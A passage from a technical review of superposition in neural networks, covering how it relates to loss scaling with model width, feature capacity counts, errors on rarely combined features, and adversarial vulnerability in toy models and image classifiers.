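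They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. With the usual positive weight decay, many feature vectors shrank to almost nothing, and the model kept only about as many features as it had dimensions. They call this weak superposition. Negative weight decay pulled every feature vector towards length 1, so the model represented all the features and let them overlap, which they call strong superposition. Weight decay had this effect at every frequency distribution they tried, so they could vary superposition and frequency separately.

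Under weak superposition, almost all the loss came from the features the model left out. If the model keeps the r most common features, the loss is about

(4/3)(p_{r+1} + p_{r+2} + … + p_m),

where 4/3 is the average squared value of an active feature. When frequencies fall as 1/i^α with α above 1 and r is about d, this sum falls as 1/d^(α−1). The other frequency laws did not produce a power law.

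Under strong superposition, the loss came from interference. The squared overlap between vectors is about 1/d, and the loss fell with d at nearly the same rate however the feature frequencies were distributed. The fitted exponents were 1.01 for exponential frequencies, 1.0 for power-law frequencies and 0.89 for linear frequencies.

In the Zipf example with a million features, a layer that keeps only the 4,096 most common features leaves out about 19 active features on a typical input. Doubling its width reduces that to about 17, so the loss falls by only 13 percent. Under strong superposition, doubling the width would roughly halve the loss.

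Liu and colleagues found that the exponent was close to the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so the loss fell faster than 1/d when frequencies were very unequal (α above 1.5). They explain this by the number of vectors that can keep all their overlaps near 1/√d, which is about d²/2. Features beyond that number must overlap more, and if frequencies fall steeply, errors on these rare features make up most of the remaining loss. Liu and colleagues observed the rule for the exponent but did not derive where the change occurs.

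Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) later revised part of this account in *Emergent phases of superposition*. They trained models on 10,000 features of equal frequency and importance, with 50 active on average. Narrow models still ignored some features completely. Wider models represented more features, and above a critical width they represented all of them. Even below that width, models represented more than d features.

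The critical width is of order k log(m/k). It comes from comparing the loss from ignoring a feature, which is the same at any width, with the interference from representing it, which grows with k and falls as 1/d. Below the critical width, most of the loss comes from ignored features, and it changes slowly with width. Above it, the loss is proportional to 1/d and grows almost as k². The 2025 study found loss roughly proportional to the number of active features, but it varied that number only between about 1 and 7.5.

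Unequal frequencies raised the critical width, because the rarest features are the last ones worth representing. They also lowered the loss, because common features took up more of the space and had less interference. Guo and colleagues tested only moderate inequality, with exponents such as 0.2, well below the value of about 1 measured for words. Their approximation is accurate only when frequencies are nearly equal.

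### The comparison with language models

Liu and colleagues then compared the toy model with four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and the matrix that scores output tokens as the dictionary. Every token had a vector of substantial length, and there were far more tokens than dimensions, so they concluded that the models are in strong superposition. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, and the mean squared overlap between token vectors was roughly 1/d.

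They fitted the models' losses on four datasets with a term proportional to 1/d^β, where d is the model's width, plus a constant for each combination of family and dataset. The fit gave β = 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred β = 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results on the Chinchilla models, another family. These exponents are evidence against the weak-superposition account, under which α near 1 would make the loss fall very slowly with width.

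It is weaker evidence that overlapping features cause the scaling. Random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, so the overlaps do not show that training arranged the vectors to reduce interference. Larger models also have more layers, so the fit cannot separate the effect of width from that of depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that width and depth should contribute similar amounts to the loss in models with well-chosen proportions. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), by two of the same researchers, proposes that loss falls inversely with both width and depth, but calls the Pythia evidence for these two relationships "less strongly conclusive" than the evidence on training time.

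Shi and colleagues accept that the fits support an empirical connection but conclude that its mechanism is not yet established. Other theories predict power laws without superposition. Dębowski derives neural scaling from Zipf's law through the growth of vocabulary and the predictability of long texts. One earlier formula that Dębowski reviews gives an exponent of 0.25 for the number of parameters. In the models Liu and colleagues examined, the number of parameters grows roughly as width to the power 2.5, so the formula implies an exponent of about 0.63 for width, well below their 0.91. But Dębowski notes that measured exponents vary widely between studies, so this comparison does not settle the question.

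The study also leaves open why language models would be in strong superposition, since their training doesn't pull vectors towards length 1. And it concerns tokens at the model's output, whereas the capacity theorems are about all the features in a layer, and nobody has measured how many of those there are.

### Counting by average loss and by guarantee

How many features fit into a layer depends heavily on whether we limit the average error or the error on each feature. With 4,096 dimensions, 50 active boolean features and random feature vectors, interference on a reading is typically √(50/4096) = 0.11. Suppose first that all features are equally frequent and share one threshold, set at its best position. The first row of this table uses the exact test of Ivanitskiy and colleagues for vectors with overlaps of equal size, if such vectors exist. The last two rows come from treating the interference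 as normally distributed.

| Standard | Number of features that fit |
|---|---|
| every reading correct on every input | about 7,000 |
| at most one wrong reading per 100 inputs on average | about 100,000 |
| at most five wrong readings per input on average | about 10¹⁴ |

A layer with trillions of readings can meet the last standard while missing four of the 50 active features on a typical input. Raising the threshold to about 0.85 removes nearly all false alarms but causes those misses. The number of false alarms falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so allowing a few misses increases the feature count by a factor of a billion.

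Unequal frequencies widen the gap, because a network can then save space by ignoring the features that contribute least to the average loss. Suppose a network has a million features to represent, an average of 50 are active per input, and it may miss an average of five of those. With equal frequencies, it has to keep 900,000 features. With frequencies proportional to 1/i, about 237,000 are enough. If frequencies fall as 1/i^1.2, the steepest exponent Peter and Søgaard measured, and the nine most common features are always on to keep the average at 50, about 24,000 are enough. The average loss would be low in all three cases, but in the last one the network would leave 97.6 percent of the features unrepresented.

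A network that keeps all its features can still treat them unequally through its thresholds. For a feature with frequency p, the threshold that minimises the average number of errors is

1/2 + (k/d) ln((1 − p)/p).

Importance doesn't appear in this formula if false alarms and misses are equally bad, because it multiplies the penalty for both. In the Zipf example, the best threshold is 0.53 for a feature that is on a tenth of the time and 0.65 for the rarest. Using these thresholds instead of 1/2 for every feature reduces the expected number of errors per input from about 3 to 0.012. If all features were equally frequent, the best threshold would leave 0.025 expected errors per input.

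The lower average comes with less reliable readings of rare features. When the rarest feature occurs, the network misses it about once in 1,200 times, compared with once in 110,000 for the feature that is on a tenth of the time. A uniform guarantee would require the same reliability for both. The difference barely affects the average loss. Combinations of rare features affect it even less, since two of the rarest would occur together only about once in 80 billion inputs if they were independent.

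## Errors when rarely combined features occur together

Suppose two features are each active on 3.5 of every million tokens, like the rarest ones in the Zipf example. If they are independent, they meet about 180 times in 15 trillion tokens, although each occurs about 52 million times. A given set of three such features has only about one chance in 1,600 of occurring together even once. The argument that such combinations cause errors has three premises:

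1. Training penalises interference between two features only on inputs where both are active.
2. Networks therefore tolerate large overlaps between features that seldom meet.
3. Inputs that combine such features then produce errors. The combination can arise by chance, through a shift in the data, or by design.

If the argument is right, a network could handle nearly all ordinary text well and still fail on particular rare combinations of features. The argument would also help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's answer.

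### When training penalises an overlap

The first premise is too strong. If φ_i · φ_j = c and only feature j is active, a linear readout of feature i gives c instead of 0. This error occurs whenever j is active, even if i and j are never active together.

A ReLU greatly reduces the loss from negative overlaps. Elhage and colleagues split the loss of their toy model by the number of active features. When features are very sparse, inputs with at most one active feature dominate the loss. On those inputs a negative overlap adds no loss, because the ReLU sets the negative reading to 0. It causes an error only when both features are active, which lowers both readings below 1. When features occur 3.5 times per million tokens and the model has no biases, a positive overlap adds about 290,000 times as much loss as a negative overlap of the same size.

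A negative bias or a threshold also removes small positive readings, but interference from other active features limits how large a positive overlap can be before it causes errors. With 20 other active features in 4,096 dimensions, this interference is typically 0.07. An overlap of +0.4 then pushes feature i over a threshold of 1/2 on about 8 percent of the occasions when only j is active, which produces about 4 million false alarms in 15 trillion tokens. An overlap of −0.4 makes the readout miss i on about 8 percent of the occasions when both are active, which is about 14 of 180. Training therefore creates strong pressure to remove the positive overlap and almost none to remove the negative one.

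New combinations of three or more features are less of a problem than their rarity suggests. If a million independent features all had this frequency, about two thirds of tokens would have at least three active features, and nearly all of those tokens would contain a triple that never occurred in training. A network could still read most of them correctly, because interference in a linear readout is a sum of pairwise overlaps, and training can keep each overlap small even if the triple never occurs. By this reasoning, a new combination should cause an error only if it also involves large overlaps.

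### Whether rarely combined features get large overlaps

Large overlaps can form when training doesn't penalize them, but they don't have to. Among a million random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.11, so no single pair of features could push a reading past a margin of 0.5. If a trained network spreads its feature vectors about as evenly, two features that rarely occur together are no more likely to cause an error when they do than two that often occur together.

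Toy models do concentrate interference on features that rarely occur together. As described earlier, they store sparse features in opposite pairs, so they can't represent both features of a pair at once, and they let mutually exclusive features interfere. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in small classifiers. When the evidence for two classes always occurred together, the classifiers gave the two classes perpendicular vectors. When the evidence for all classes was independent, the angles were arbitrary and varied between training runs. (A 2025 version of the paper was titled *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*.)

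Opposite pairs would cause a language model very few errors on ordinary text. If a million independent features with the frequency above formed 500,000 opposite pairs, at least one pair would have both features active on only about one token in 160,000.

It is unclear whether language models have pairs of features that overlap strongly but rarely occur together. Researchers have found large overlaps mostly between related features, such as neighbouring weekdays, which often occur together. Liu and colleagues found that the mean squared overlap between output token vectors is about 1/d, as it would be for random vectors, but a few large overlaps might not noticeably change that average. Researchers could look for such pairs by comparing the overlaps in an autoencoder's dictionary with how often the latents fire together, although hedging would distort the comparison.

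### Unusual but natural combinations

The third premise is easiest to test with images, because researchers can choose which objects appear together. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They measured how often each pair of words occurred together in the 400 million captions used to train it, then divided by the frequency expected if the words occurred independently. The logarithm of this ratio is the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI distinguishes an unusual pairing of common objects from a pairing that is infrequent only because the objects are rare.

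They generated 200,000 images, each showing an object for CLIP to classify and a second object. Accuracy rose with the pair's PMI, with a correlation of 0.97, and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5 percent of pairs than for the bottom 5 percent. The gap was only slightly smaller in larger models, falling from 14.8 points in the smallest to 13.4 in the largest. Pasting a small picture of a second object into ordinary photographs gave a similar result, with a correlation of 0.75 and a gap of 10 points.

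These results support the prediction that unusual combinations cause more errors, but they don't show that overlapping feature vectors are the reason. A familiar companion also helps identify an object, so part of the gap may come from common pairs raising accuracy, as in constructive interference. Comparing each pair with an image of the object alone would show how much common pairs help and how much rare ones hurt. The fine-tuning results also count somewhat against a simple overlap explanation. Training CLIP on edited photographs cut the gap on new edited photographs from 10 points to 1, but hardly changed the relation between PMI and accuracy on the generated images. If training had separated the vectors of the objects involved, both should have improved. CLIP may instead have learned to ignore small pasted pictures.

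A shift in the data can make a rare combination common. Suppose the two features from the start of this section form an opposite pair, and each is active on 5 percent of tokens in some specialised documents. If they are independent within those documents, both are active on 0.25 percent of tokens, 200 million times the rate in the whole corpus. An error that was negligible in training would then occur about once every 400 tokens.

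### Features chosen against the dictionary

An adversary who knows the dictionary can activate the features whose vectors align best with one readout, which can cause errors even if no single overlap is large. Li and colleagues prove that guarding against this raises the width needed for pairwise ANDs to order k² log m.

In the earlier example of a million random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, eight well-chosen features are enough to switch on a readout by mistake. Eight features picked at random would do this to any readout less than once in 10²³ inputs, so random testing would never find the problem.

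This would be difficult to carry out with real text. The opponent needs an accurate estimate of the dictionary and a text that activates the eight features and few others, but a text about eight unrelated things also has a language, a style and many other properties. Some of the features for these properties would lower the reading, and others would raise it further.

### A small push on the activations

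Li and colleagues prove that an opponent who can change the activations directly can make one output wrong by adding a vector of length about 1, which is small compared with the activation vector's length of about √k. For the AND of features i and j, the readout adds the two readings and compares the sum with a threshold.

1. If one of the two features is on, the sum is 1 without interference. With the threshold at 3/2, the push has to raise it by 0.5.
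2. The most efficient direction is φ_i + φ_j, which has length √2. A push of length t in that direction raises the sum by √2 · t, so t = 0.35 is enough.
3. With 25 active features, the activation vector has length 5, so the push is 7 percent of its length.

A push in a random direction usually changes the sum by only √2 · t/√d. At a width of 4,096, it would need a length of about 23 to cause an error, more than four times the length of the activation vector. The layer therefore withstands large amounts of random noise but not a small push in the right direction. Li and colleagues also prove that if the layer is wider than the minimum for typical inputs by a fixed percentage, then with high probability every output stays correct under any push below a certain fixed length.

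This weakness would exist even without superposition. If every feature had its own perpendicular direction, a push of 0.35 towards φ_i + φ_j would still break the AND, and the activation vector would still have length √k. Interference only reduces the push needed, by using up part of the margin. The result is about pushes to activations, and someone who can change only the input is limited to the pushes that earlier layers allow. Later layers may also absorb small pushes, as the activation plateaus in language models suggest.

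### Small changes to many inputs

Superposition matters when an attacker changes the inputs to a layer. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, ignoring the ReLU and bias, output i is the sum of all input values x_j weighted by φ_i · φ_j. Only x_i has any weight without superposition, but superposition gives many other inputs small weights, so an attacker can shift output i by changing each of them slightly in the right direction.

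If the changes have a total length of δ and the feature vectors have length 1, the largest possible effect on output i is

δ · √(Σ (φ_i · φ_j)²) = δ/√D_i, summed over all j including i,

where D_i is the fractional dimensionality defined earlier. The largest squared error that an attack can cause is therefore proportional to 1/D_i, the number of features per dimension. The effect is δ without superposition and 1.4δ for opposite pairs. For a million evenly spread features in 4,096 dimensions it is about 16δ.

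Elhage and colleagues tested such attacks with changes limited to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension, as the formula predicts. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are other good explanations.

The attack changes many features by tiny amounts, so it requires graded features. Strictly boolean features can't take values such as 0.001, so an attacker would have to switch whole features on or off. The boolean model therefore leaves out one of the main ways superposition could make a network fragile.

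In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a stronger attack. They trained 30 models, varying the share of active features from 100 to 10 percent. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dropped sharply when features formed opposite pairs. The formula does not predict that drop, and Gorton and Lewis do not explain it.

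They also tested the reverse effect using adversarial training, in which models train on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. This reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average overlap in the ordinary model was about twice that in the robust one. But robust models were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters as well as their amount. Elhage and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training reduced superposition, but removed it completely only when the attacks were 80 percent as long as the input.

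### Why different models share weaknesses

Attacks designed for one network often work on another. Stevinson and colleagues attribute this to correlations in the data, which can lead separately trained networks to arrange their feature vectors similarly. In their toy task, each class has a group of input values, and a network must identify the group with the largest sum. The network has two linear layers and a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than there are classes.

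They can recompute the correct answer after any change to the input, and they count an attack as successful only if the network's answer changes while the correct one does not. The most efficient attack from class s to class t changes each input i in proportion to

φ_i · (r_t − r_s),

where φ_i is the input's vector in the bottleneck and r_t and r_s are the readouts of the two classes. It therefore also changes inputs that belong to neither class, if their vectors overlap with the difference. Attacks found by following the gradient had a cosine similarity with this formula of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This agreement is only weak evidence, since the formula is itself the gradient of the difference between the two scores in a linear network.

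The transfer experiment is more informative. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with seven classes and two dimensions on three kinds of data, then tested attacks designed for one network on other networks trained on the same kind of data.

| Correlation in the training data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| none | 5% |
| each class tied to a partner class | 33% |
| neighbouring classes in a ring tend to occur together | 98% |

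Each training run arranged the classes differently when the inputs were independent, but runs with the ring arranged them in the same order. Two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attack, because rotating all the vectors together leaves their overlaps unchanged. The more the data constrain which features occur together, the more often separately trained networks get the same inputs wrong.

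Reducing superposition also removed the weakness in this task. With as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, accuracy under attack fell from 99 to 11 percent as the number of classes per dimension rose from one to four. With a five-dimensional bottleneck, it fell from 92 to 34 percent.

However, the task makes this result likely. The correct answer is a linear function of the inputs, which a network with enough dimensions can compute exactly. Any input change that alters such a network's answer also alters the correct answer. Tiny changes to many pixels never turn a photograph of a truck into one of a car, so an image classifier can be vulnerable for reasons this task leaves out.

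### Results from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also put a bottleneck before the output of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used only the class vectors to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the other eight. The last column shows the correlation between the predicted and actual effects.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack | Correlation with prediction |
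|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

The predictions were much better in narrow bottlenecks, so overlaps between class vectors do shape the attacks. Some of this improvement is unavoidable, because with two dimensions all ten scores depend on two numbers and can't change independently. Strong weight decay had a similar effect without an explicit bottleneck. As the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

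Overall vulnerability hardly changed, however. With ten dimensions for ten classes, attacks still reduced accuracy from 89 to 14 percent. The attacks left 15 percent of correct answers intact, slightly less than the 20 percent with two dimensions. Superposition of the class vectors therefore can't be the main reason these networks are vulnerable, although features in earlier layers may still be in superposition. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

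Studies of adversarial training give mixed results on whether robust classifiers have less superposition. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. Sparse autoencoders with the same number of active latents reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Like other reconstruction results, this one would be more convincing with a comparison to noise that has the same covariance as the activations.

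They also found that a strong attack raised the number of active latents in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a weaker attack raised it only to 128. The larger increase could occur because attacks work by activating many interfering features. It could also occur because autoencoders trained on ordinary images describe unusual activations poorly.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. They measured each autoencoder latent's share of total activation and took the exponential of the entropy of those shares. This "effective number of features" equals the number of latents if all have equal shares, and is lower if a few dominate. Adversarial training raised it by up to a factor of two in two-class classifiers, but lowered it by up to 60 percent in ten-class classifiers. It also fell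 in single-layer networks with 8 hidden units and rose in those with 512.

These findings may be compatible. Gorton and Lewis used a fairly small network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and Bereska and colleagues would expect a reduction for such a hard task. Bereska and colleagues' measure doesn't capture the angles between feature vectors, so a wide network could gain features and still have less harmful interference. But their results show that robustness doesn't always require fewer features per dimension.

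### Rival explanations

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) attributes adversarial examples to patterns in the data that are highly predictive but fragile. A classifier trained for accuracy uses these patterns even though people can't recognise them and tiny changes can reverse them. On this account, the network detects its features correctly but relies on the wrong ones.

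Their best-known experiment, as Gorton and Lewis describe it, trained a network on images that had been altered to make a classifier predict a wrong class, and that were labelled with that class. The network then performed well on clean images, which suggests that the changes contained real information about the target class. The interference account is also consistent with this, because in the formula of Stevinson and colleagues, inputs belonging to the target class usually get the largest increase. An attack that exploits interference therefore also adds real evidence for the target, so the experiment does not clearly distinguish between the two accounts.

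*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes a position between them, arguing that fragile features can be entangled with robust ones, so a change that looks meaningless may still be related to something people recognise. Stevinson and colleagues similarly suggest that the same feature can be robust if its vector is perpendicular to the directions that matter for a decision, and fragile if it overlaps with them.

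The other main rival is the linear account that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2015, in which tiny changes to many inputs add up. A simple classifier might multiply each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image by a weight and add the results. If the weights are equal in size and their squares sum to 1, changing every value by 2/255 in the most harmful direction moves the score by 0.43, while changes of the same size with random signs move it by only about 0.008. For an image with 150,528 values, the harmful change moves the score by 3. This classifier has no hidden layer in which features could share dimensions, so it is vulnerable without superposition.

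Some experiments can tell these accounts apart:

- Changing the number of dimensions while keeping the task fixed tests whether superposition is responsible. It had a large effect in the toy task and almost none on the overall vulnerability of the vision transformers.
- Comparing networks trained on the same data but with different arrangements of feature vectors tests why attacks transfer. If fragile patterns in the data were the whole explanation, attacks should transfer between such networks. In the toy task with independent inputs they rarely did, but that task has no fragile patterns to begin with, so one would have to add some for a fair test.
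- Reducing superposition in a large classifier without changing anything else would be the most direct test. Gorton and Lewis point out that nobody has a method for doing this.

The evidence so far suggests that interference is one of several causes. It better explains which unrelated features an attack changes than why attacks succeed.

### What is known about language models

None of these attack experiments used a language model. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that their mechanism will remain relevant in larger models, because the number of features probably grows with the number of dimensions. They also cite evidence that, without adversarial training, larger language models are only slightly more robust than smaller ones. Bereska and colleagues found thousands of effective features in an early layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, but did not test whether these features made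 the model easier to attack.

The closest evidence comes from Qu and Xie, who tested LLaVA, which connects CLIP's image vectors to a language model. Its accuracy correlated with PMI at 0.70 on questions about text in images and 0.62 on more general questions. LLaVA also tended to answer "yes" when a question mentioned things that often occur together, regardless of the right answer. The errors may already be present in CLIP's image vectors, though, so they don't show that rare combinations interfere within the language model.

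Hewitt's steering vectors can have an unrelated effect when added together, but this is even weaker evidence because the vectors may not correspond to features that occur in text.

A better test would vary rarity and overlap separately. Researchers could select pairs of features that almost never occur together in the training data, some with large negative overlaps and some nearly perpendicular, then write natural sentences containing each pair. If interference causes the errors, the model should do worse on the pairs with large overlaps. If it does equally badly on both, a simpler explanation would be that it saw too few examples to learn how the two features combine. The test should include pairs that often occur together as a control, because the overlap between two features may also reflect how similar their meanings are.
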